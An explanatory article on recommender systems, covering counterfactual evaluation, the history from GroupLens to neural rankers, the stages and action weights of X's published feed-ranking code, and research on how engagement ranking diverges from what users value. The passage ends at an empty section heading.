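# Recommender systems that shape their users: how they work, what they do to people, and how to design them responsibly

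## What a recommender system is and what it decides

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a pool too large to look through. The items can be posts, videos, products, songs or anything else a service offers. Recommender systems produce Netflix's rows of films, Amazon's product suggestions and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Unlike a search engine, which starts from a query, a recommender system usually starts from what the service already knows about the person, mostly their past activity there.

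A very large number of people use these systems every day. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes Messenger and WhatsApp, which people use mainly for messages, so somewhat fewer people scroll through a ranked feed.

### Prediction and decision

Much of the engineering goes into predicting how likely a person is to click on a video or watch it to the end. The service then has to use the prediction to choose what to show. Joachims, London and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations as treatments*, compare the service to a doctor, who sees how a patient fares under the treatment given but never how the same patient would have fared under another. A recommender system likewise collects responses only to the items it showed.

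A recommender system predicts what a user would click and uses that prediction to decide what the user can click. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so the next day's weather will show whether it was wrong. But if a recommender underrates a new singer and keeps the singer out of the feed, users can't click on the singer's songs, so their behaviour can't reveal the mistake.

Accurate predictions can also lead to useless decisions. The late John Riedl, a pioneer of the field, used to say that he could build a supermarket recommender with a very high purchase rate by printing a sign that read "buy bananas and bread" (Konstan and Terveen, 2021, *Human-centered recommender systems*). Nearly everyone who bought the bananas would have bought them without the sign, so the purchase rate would not show whether the sign had any effect.

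The rule that turns what the system knows about a user into a choice of items is its policy. A bookseller who presses this week's bestseller on every customer follows one policy, and a bookseller who first asks what the customer last enjoyed follows another. In the notation of Joachims and colleagues, x is the context (the user, the time of day), a is the item shown, and r(x, a) is the reward, a number standing for the response, such as 1 if the user finished the film and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy π is the average reward it would earn:

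U(π) = E[r(x, a)], averaged over contexts x and over the items a that π picks in each.

The designers choose r, and everything the system treats as success follows from that choice.

Estimating U(π) for a new policy is hard because the old policy produced the data. Suppose a streaming service suggested one film on each of 1,000 visits by similar users, showing a superhero film 900 times and a Scandinavian thriller 100 times. Users finished the superhero film on 360 visits and the thriller on 60, so the superhero film's raw total is six times higher. The standard correction divides each logged reward by the probability that the old policy would show that item. Each finished thriller then counts ten times (1 divided by 0.1), and the estimate for a policy that always shows the thriller is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for a policy that always shows the superhero film,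 so the correction reverses the ranking.

Because the correction uses sixty viewings to represent six hundred, chance can distort the result more. The correction also works only for items that the old policy had some chance of showing. If the service never suggested the thriller, we can't use the log to calculate how people would have liked it.

### From GroupLens to neural rankers

Elaine Rich built what may be the first recommender system, Grundy, in 1979. It asked people questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people liked, established the field in the 1990s. GroupLens, a system for Usenet discussion boards, asked readers to rate articles from 1 to 5. It predicted how a reader would rate an unread article by using the ratings of people whose past ratings were similar. Ringo did much the same for music,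 and a Bellcore system did it for films. These three systems didn't need descriptions of the items' content.

Comparing every user with every other became too slow for large shops, so Amazon computed relationships among items instead. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its rating predictions by 10 percent. The contest took nearly three years and drew many machine-learning researchers into the field, but Netflix never replaced its own algorithms with the winning entry. Konstan and Terveen call the contest a disaster from the human-centred point of view, though one "out of which great things bloomed". Entrants had to predict ratings of films that people had already watched, which are the films least worth recommending. The scoring also treated an error on a film that would never be recommended the same as an error on one at the top of the list.

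Social media services applied recommendation to the feed. Facebook's early formula for ranking posts, known as EdgeRank, combined the user's closeness to the poster, a weight for the type of interaction, and a factor that lowered the score of older posts. Around 2011 Facebook replaced it with machine learning, which used more than 100,000 factors by 2013. The largest services now score items with neural networks that have billions of parameters.

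The pool of posts a feed draws from changed as much as the formula for ranking them. In November 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, rejected the US government's claim that Meta held a monopoly, partly because the old distinction between social networking and social media no longer held. The court found that friends' content now takes up 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram, according to SpaceDaily. When a feed only reordered friends' posts, a user's choice of friends limited what the ranker could show, but that limit doesn't apply to a feed of strangers' videos.

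### Users, creators, advertisers and the platform

Users, creators, advertisers and the platform all have a stake in which items rank first. Users look at the items, creators make them, advertisers pay for attention, and the platform runs the system and collects the money. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.4 billion, almost 98 percent, came from advertising.

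Someone with a dripping tap opens a video app. The best result for this user is to watch a ninety-second clip that shows which washer to replace, then close the app. A creator with a twelve-minute video on the same repair wants the user to watch that one and subscribe. A hardware chain wants to reach the user before the tap is fixed, and the platform can sell more advertising the longer the user stays. These interests can conflict even if nobody has bad intentions. The ranker has to put one video first, and the reward its designers chose determines whose interest counts most.

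### What behaviour can and cannot tell a platform

Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. If a user watches a twelve-minute video to the end, the system logs twelve minutes of engagement, whether the user enjoyed the video or was looking for one part of it. Implicit feedback is evidence of preference that the system infers from such behaviour. For example, it may guess that the user liked the video because they watched all twelve minutes. Explicit feedback is evidence that the user gives on purpose, by tapping "not interested" or answering a survey.

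Platforms rely on implicit feedback because it is plentiful and requires no effort from the user. In the 1990s, the GroupLens researchers found that time spent reading Usenet articles was a good substitute for ratings, but that finding may not apply to videos that start by themselves. Explicit feedback is also imperfect. When the Bellcore team had people rate the same films twice, six weeks apart, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, where perfect consistency would give 1.

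A person's revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want, and their stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Someone who resolves to watch more documentaries but spends the evening on cooking clips has a stated preference for the first and a revealed preference for the second. The judge in the Meta case had to weigh the two kinds of evidence against each other. The government pointed to surveys of unhappy consumers and to Meta's neglect of posts from friends. *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the court attributed the survey results mainly to the tone of press coverage and saw the shift to strangers' videos as a response to consumer preferences. "Whatever users might say they desire", the judge wrote, these videos seem to be what attracts them. *Meta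 Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes this line but objects that redactions hide what Meta's experiments measured, and suggests that it was probably the amount of use.

The objection has merit because behaviour depends on the ranking as well as on the person. In 2025, changes to the ranking on Threads, Meta's text-based app, raised time spent there by 10 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. Time spent could have risen because the new feed suited people better or only because it was harder to stop using.

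A feedback loop arises when recommendations affect behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. A café owner who moves the best-selling cake to the front of the counter will sell more of it, partly because it is at the front. If the owner then treats those sales as more proof of what customers like, the cake will stay at the front.

### How experiments report effects

To find out what a feed does to people, researchers need to know what the same people would have done with a different feed. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles on such effects and separated observational studies from controlled ones. An observational study examines behaviour under the system as it is. If it finds that heavy users of a feed are angrier than light users, the reason may be that angry people use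 the feed more.

Random assignment deals with that problem. A computer randomly decides who gets the altered feed (the treatment group) and who keeps the usual one (the control group). In large groups, this evens out age, temper, politics and everything else, so a difference that appears afterwards is very probably due to the feed. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, but rarely let outsiders see the results. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that on a social network, even in a well-run test, people in the control group still read and talk to people in the treatment group, so the altered feed partly affects them too.

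Researchers report results in a few standard units. If 20 percent of the control group and 22 percent of the treatment group say they read the news yesterday, the effect is 2 percentage points, or a 10 percent increase. The second figure sounds much bigger, and journalists often don't specify which they mean.

For outcomes with no natural unit, such as a score on a mood questionnaire, researchers report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would raise someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 would raise them to about the 69th.

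A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval around the 2-point news effect runs from roughly 0.9 to 3.1 points. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about −1.6 to 5.6, so the smaller experiment's results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in news reading to a substantial rise. People often misread an interval that includes zero, as this one does, as proof that the feed did nothing.

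### Human-centred engineering

An experiment can measure only the outcomes its designers thought to include. In human-centred engineering, engineers try to find out early which outcomes those should be. They study the people the system will affect, base its requirements on those people's needs, build it, test it with them, and revise it. The University of Minnesota's *GroupLens* laboratory, which grew out of the Usenet project, holds that people and their values belong at every stage of this process.

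The laboratory learned some of this from users of MovieLens, the film recommender it runs. About a month after it switched MovieLens to the faster item-based method, users began to complain that the new recommendations were not "bold enough" and felt less personal. Researchers went on to study qualities that accuracy scores don't measure. In a 2005 experiment that Konstan and Terveen describe, users preferred more varied lists of recommendations even though they rated the individual items lower. Later work found that too much novelty lowers satisfaction.

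Konstan and Terveen call the research programme that pursues such questions human-centred recommender systems. Its current organisers, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), divide the work into three themes in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*: understanding people through more than their clicks, involving them in steering the system, and attending to its effects on them and on society. Neighbouring programmes on "trustworthy" and "responsible" recommenders concentrate on properties such as robustness, privacy and fairness. The human-centred programme includes these and adds the question of whether the person is better off.

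The programme has also produced tools for surveying users. One is ResQue, a 32-item questionnaire that, according to *HELM* (2026), covers the quality of recommendations, the interface and what users intend to do next. The programme is still small. Its first workshop, in 2025, received 14 submissions and accepted six.

It also leaves open what to do when the goals of users conflict with those of the organisations that deal with them, as they did over the dripping tap, since Konstan and Terveen want recommender systems to serve both. Some researchers would therefore make users and creators co-designers with a say over the goals. They argue that a user study run by the designers still tests the designers' idea of a good result.

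### The full cycle

When a woman opens a video app, the first stage, retrieval, narrows millions of videos to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The ranker then scores each candidate, usually by predicting what she will do with it. The policy turns the scores into an order, and the app shows her the top of the list. She watches some videos and skips others, without knowing what was left out. The service logs what she does and retrains the ranker on her log and everyone else's. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan describe the system's side as three alternating steps: recommend, collect the responses, retrain.

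She changes too. By the end of the evening she may have tired of one comedian and become interested in woodworking through a recommended clip she would never have searched for. When she watches a second woodworking video the next evening, the log records it as her taste. Recommendations can even shift her judgement of what she sees. A 2003 experiment, which Konstan and Terveen recount, showed that recommendations alter how people perceive the recommended items, so an error can spread through later ratings that might be expected to correct it.

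## How a feed is assembled and ranked

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is the best place to see how a platform narrows millions of posts to the few dozen on a screen. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X first released the code on 20 January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. The next big update came almost four months later, on 15 May. People could read the January code but couldn't run it (Bessi, *xAI*, 2026). The May version included a small trained model and a script that runs the main stages in order. On 13 August, X added the numbers used in its ranking formula.

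### Gathering the candidates

When a user opens the app, X's servers fetch her recent history (what she liked, replied to and shared) and details such as the list of accounts she follows. They then collect candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the code's documentation. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts she follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches for posts from accounts she doesn't follow.

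Running a large model over every post on the network each time someone opens the app would take far too long, so Phoenix retrieves posts with a two-tower model. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for each post. The system measures how well a user and a post match by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

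Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first standing roughly for woodworking and the second for football. The woman's vector is (0.9, 0.2), and a photo of a home-made bookcase has the vector (0.8, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A match report at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.27, so the bookcase is the better candidate. Real vectors are much longer, with 256 numbers in the small model that X released in May, and the individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. Because a post's vector doesn't depend on who is looking, the system can compute it in advance. When the request comes in, the system needs only the woman's vector and a fast search for the largest dot products.

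This method is fast but crude, because the first network has to summarise the woman before it knows which post she will be compared with. If retrieval misses a post, the ranker cannot recover it.

Before scoring, the system removes duplicates, posts over a set age, the woman's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. Most of these filters apply her own choices or do simple housekeeping, but X's staff chose the age limit. A feed that drops everything older than a few days will favour news and quarrels over a good explanation from last year.

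### Scoring each post separately

The ranker in Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. X adapted it from the code of Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. The ranker takes in the woman's history and the candidate posts and estimates, for each post, how likely she is to take each of a list of actions.

In a transformer, the calculation for each element of the input can normally draw on all the others, through an operation called attention. X blocks attention between candidates, so the calculation for the bookcase photo can use the woman's history but not the other posts under consideration. The photo's score therefore doesn't depend on which posts happen to be in the same batch, and the system can store and reuse it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August code, found that the system keeps up to 750 scored posts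 for three minutes. If she refreshes the feed within that time, she may get another selection from the same pool.

The block also means that the ranker can't detect when two candidates contain the same joke. Each might deserve a high score alone, but few people want to read both. X applies separate rules after scoring to handle repetition.

The May documentation lists 15 predicted actions. Eleven are positive or neutral, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo and lingering on a post. The other four are tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The August code predicts about sixty quantities. Choosing what to predict is the first large value judgement in the ranking, because anything left out can't affect the score directly. The app can record all 15 actions on the May list as they happen, but that doesn't establish that they are the right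 ones to predict.

### The weighted score

The system combines the predictions with a simple formula:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The Σ means the system does the multiplication for every action and adds up the results. The weights are positive for actions X wants to encourage and negative for blocks, mutes, reports and "not interested" taps.

The example below uses the formula to rank two posts, with the weights from the August code and invented probabilities. One post is the bookcase photo, which the woman would probably like and scroll past. The other is a complaint about cyclists, which she would be less likely to like but more likely to argue with.

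| Action | Weight | Probability for bookcase photo | Probability for cyclist complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The photo scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.200. The complaint scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.03 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.157, so the photo ranks first. If only the weight on replies changes, from 5 to 13.5, the value Twitter used in 2023, the photo scores 0.285 and the complaint 0.412, so the complaint ranks first. The order switches at a reply weight of about 7.2. The ranking changes even though the woman's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same.

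### What the weights have been

Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, criticised the release as missing key parameters and the data. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, nevertheless found a set of weights in an accompanying text file. Relative to a repost, a like counted half as much, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author then answered 75 times as much. The company later revised the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed the new values, which halved the weight on replies to 13.5.

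The January and May 2026 releases included the formula but not the current weights, which the August release added. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the main values. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) gives a fuller list with the same figures. The 2023 value for reports in the table below comes from *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post about the 2026 code.

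| Action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 0 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since the weights multiply predictions from different models and the newer formula has many more terms. Still, X evidently decided that a visit to the author's profile should no longer help a post. The largest positive weight in the August list is 20, for copying a link to share it elsewhere. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8, tapping "not interested" −43.2 and blocking the author −31.2.

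These weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it already has. In a popular misreading, people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. Antipov explains that X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this. On average, the predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would barely affect the score if their weight were small. In the example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report takes 0.023 off the complaint's score, which nearly cancels the 0.03 it gets from likes.

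A weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, so the weight of 20 for copying a link doesn't show that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like.

The formula's treatment of lingering has also changed. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed the fact that the 2023 formula did not appear to predict whether a user would pause on a post. It argued that rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 formula rewards predicted viewing time at 0.004 per second. At that rate, 25 expected seconds add as much to the score as a 20 percent chance of a like, although the way the model scales its predictions could change that comparison.

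X has also changed a weight because of the posts the old one promoted. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote in August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make people angry. Angry replies had led the system to show people more of these posts, so X increased the reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but according to the walk-through the code adds 15 to the usual 5, which quadruples the weight. The bonus applies only to original posts whose author and viewer follow each other. If the bookcase photo came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.200 to 0.350. Bier said the change had greatly reduced ragebait, but Engadget's reporter still saw plenty of it.

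### Adjusting the order

The weighted sum isn't the final score. The August code makes several further adjustments, and each reflects somebody's idea of a good feed.

One adjustment reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author, because X's designers chose to give up some predicted engagement for more variety. The multiplier for an author's nth post is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent, and later ones approach a floor of 25 percent. If the woman's favourite author posts eight times in a morning, she will probably see fewer of those posts near the top than if the feed were ranked by predicted engagement alone.

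Another adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If the complaint about cyclists came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.157 to 0.117. The same reduction applies to replies and reposts by people the woman follows, so only their original posts are exempt.

X's code can help new authors by lifting one post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. This gives the system a chance to learn how people respond to the post, but it takes a place that would otherwise have gone to a post with a higher predicted score.

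A final diversity step compares the leading candidates with one another and penalises those that are too similar. A setting, currently 0.65, controls the balance between score and variety. At 1, only the scores would count.

### The second round of filters

According to the walk-through, the system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates but shows only 35. The other 15 are spares in case safety filters remove posts after ranking. These filters look for spam, malicious links, violent images and hate speech, among other things, and can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it.

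The filters are stricter for posts from strangers. If the viewer follows the author, the system skips 26 of the checks. One reason is that X tunes some of its spam detectors to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also flag many innocent posts. X accepts these mistakes when recommending posts from strangers, but is more reluctant to hide a post from someone who chose to follow its author. This may explain why some authors keep getting responses from their followers but stop reaching new readers. These authors often suspect a "shadowban", an unannounced restriction on their posts.

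Some filters implement laws. The August code includes one for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted in a comment. In September, Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that X had begun to notify users of such restrictions on their posts.

Advertising can change the order after these steps. By default, the system separates posts that are safe to place beside an advertisement from those that aren't, and it may rearrange the feed so that advertisements appear next to safe posts. Advertisers' interests can therefore affect which post the woman sees first, even though the weighted score doesn't include them.

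### Recommenders that generate their choices

X uses a language-model architecture to score posts that another stage has already found. Some newer systems instead generate recommendations directly. They give each video a "semantic ID", a short sequence of codes derived from the video's content, so that similar videos tend to have similar codes. The model then recommends a video by generating its codes, much as a language model generates the next words of a sentence.

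*OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. OneRec replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model. The engineers train it on viewing histories, then use reinforcement learning, which assigns a reward to each recommendation the model generates and adjusts the model to increase those rewards. At the time of the report, OneRec handled a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version. It increased the time people spent in the main app by 0.54 percent and in the lighter one by 1.24 percent, and it cost about a tenth as much to run as the older pipeline.

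Google's system for YouTube, described in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), keeps more of the usual structure. It concentrates on retrieval, so a ranker can still score the results. The engineers start with a language model already trained on ordinary text, continue its training on YouTube data, and then teach it to generate the semantic IDs of videos that a user may want. In their experiments, PLUM retrieved videos substantially better than a heavily optimised production model. Starting with a language model is attractive because it has already learned something about the subject of a new video before anyone has watched it.

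These systems differ in what people decide directly. X's staff set a weight for each action, and anyone with the file can see that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. In OneRec, the main part of the reward comes from a second neural network, which learns to combine predictions about clicks, likes, comments and viewing time into one preference score. The engineers still choose which behaviour this network learns from, but outsiders have no short list of weights to read.

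Removing hand-built features has a similar effect. A feature is a fact about the user or the post that engineers choose to feed into the model, such as how often the user and the poster have exchanged replies. Twitter's 2023 ranker used hundreds of them. X announced in 2026 that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that the transformer now learns what is relevant from people's engagement histories. This greatly simplifies the engineering and may let the model find patterns nobody thought to measure. But engineers could remove a hand-built feature they suspected of doing harm and see what changed, whereas a pattern the transformer has learned has no name or line of code, so they would first have to find it by testing the model.

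A researcher quoted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk doesn't need programmers to write a right-wing slant into the code if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The mechanism is plausible, and Bier's account of angry replies fits part of it. But whether such a slant exists, and how large it is, can't be determined from the code. That requires measuring what the feed shows people.

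### What outsiders can check

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the code then available "redacted" and worried that it gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit. The August release answers part of this criticism by including the weights, many of the filters and the code for training and running Phoenix. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could run the ranker outside the company, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

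Outsiders can now answer questions about the ranking rules. They can confirm that the formula doesn't include a count of past reports, or work out how much it lowers the score of a fourth post by the same author. They can also use invented predictions to calculate how a different reply weight would change the order of posts.

Reconstructing a real person's feed requires that person's history and the pool of posts available at that moment, but X supplies synthetic data for experiments instead. The formula treats every reply alike, so whether it favours thoughtful conversation or abuse depends on which posts the model predicts people will reply to, and experiments on synthetic histories can't show that.

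Outsiders also can't confirm from the code alone that X's servers are running it. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web tool based on the 2023 weights, X can test different weights on different groups and adjust them by user or region. In July 2026 Musk said that X would invite third parties to verify that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That would be a much stronger test than reading the repository, if the reviewers could choose which requests to examine and see the settings for each experimental group.

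X has also begun letting some users download a summary of the labels it applied to their account and posts over the past month, through a tool called Under the Hood. The company says it wants people to be able to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). A user whose audience has suddenly shrunk can check for a spam label. If there isn't one, the ranker may have predicted that fewer people would respond, and the labels won't explain why.

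## The gap between engagement and what users value

X's formula adds up predicted actions, and most large platforms rank their feeds similarly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Reddit among the platforms that switched to ranking by predicted engagement from a chronological feed or some other method. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and draws on published and leaked company documents.

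### Why platforms predict engagement

Engagement is plentiful and arrives quickly. When the woman with the video app finishes a clip or swipes it away, the ranker gets a new training example within seconds. Engagement also brings in advertising money.

Ranking by engagement also seems to keep people coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives this as the reason platforms rely on it. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently use the service more over the long run than people with chronological feeds. In 2016, Twitter put a group of users on a chronological feed and kept them there for years. They saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

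"Maximising engagement" can mean several things inside one company. The ranking formula uses the predicted chance of a click or a reply. Before launching a change, a team usually tests it for a week or two and counts clicks and views. Over six to twelve months, managers may judge the team by comparing users who got its changes with a group that didn't. The whole company may aim for more daily users or more revenue. Executives who want people to still be using the app next year can end up with a feed that ranks by the next click, because they can measure clicks soon enough to act on them.

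Engagement is an easily measured proxy for something hard to measure, which is whether people are glad of what they saw. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) arranges signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. Someone who stops scrolling at a photo of a car crash is probably acting on impulse, while someone who looks up an author and follows them has thought about it a little. A ranking formula can convert both signals to numbers and add them together. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

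### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. The paper's model describes how a platform can misread its users in the same way, even if its only goal is to make them happy.

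In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive self is likely to behave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's benefit as the user's true benefit.

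Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

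Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still watches p/(1 − p) further items on average. This gives two formulas:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in the benefit formula is a deduction for the time the user spends on unwanted items, when she gains nothing and could be doing something else. If the total would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

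Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the woman wants five videos on average. The table shows the results as the platform chooses increasingly moreish videos and nothing else changes.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Her sessions double in length while her benefit from them falls to zero. They are longest just before she quits the app, so the platform's analysts would see usage climb steadily and then collapse.

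Suppose instead that the platform finds videos that hold her interest for longer and never hook her. If q rises from 0.8 to 0.875 while p stays at 0, her sessions again lengthen from five videos to eight, but her benefit rises from 5 to 8, whereas the moreish videos left her with a benefit of 2. Average session length is the same in both cases, so a platform that looks only at that figure can't tell whether it has helped or harmed her.

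Engagement and benefit can diverge even when users don't watch impulsively. For the user with the dripping tap, good repair videos might be worth 5 each and solve the problem after two. Subtracting 1 per video for the user's time leaves a benefit of 8. A rambling series worth 2 an episode might take five episodes, leaving a benefit of 5. A platform that maximises session length will choose the series.

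Moreishness is not always bad, since a video that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the woman's benefit first grows from 5 to about 6.5, when her sessions average about six videos. It then declines, reaching zero when they average between 14 and 15. Raising engagement therefore benefits her up to a point, but session lengths don't show where that point is.

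Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest that the content has become more moreish, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. So does a sharp drop in viewing when the app inserts reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose surveying users after sessions to find out whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length.

The model is deliberately simple. Every item comes from the same pool, and users don't form habits. It also assumes that what users want on reflection, not on impulse, is what is good for them. But someone who planned an evening of documentaries and enjoyed cooking clips instead may have made a bad plan.

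### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, but kept them hidden at first. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed the person both sets together in random order.

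For each tweet, participants reported the emotions they thought the author was expressing, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and said how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the opposing one.

Tweets from the engagement-based ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27. For political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 46 percent contained hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also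 made readers slightly happier, which suggests that the ranking favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings of any kind.

Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The chronological tweets came from accounts that participants followed, so their choice of whom to follow can't by itself explain the difference.

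In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues reordered each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, didn't, or was indifferent. The top ten contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ten from Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so people apparently disliked hostility mainly when it was aimed at them.

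A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore be calmer but also more one-sided. Twitter's engagement ranking had raised the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues found a possible way to avoid this trade-off. When they broke ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally by ranking the less hostile ones higher, attacks on the other side fell a great deal without the feed becoming more one-sided.

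The reordering used only about twenty tweets per reader, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so the results may underestimate what a platform could do with thousands. If a reader's twenty tweets contained no polite post from an opponent, the new order couldn't include one. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Judging tweets one by one in a survey gives people more time to reflect than they take when scrolling. That makes the survey a better measure of considered preferences, but it may also encourage answers that people think make them look good.

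### Values and replies on X

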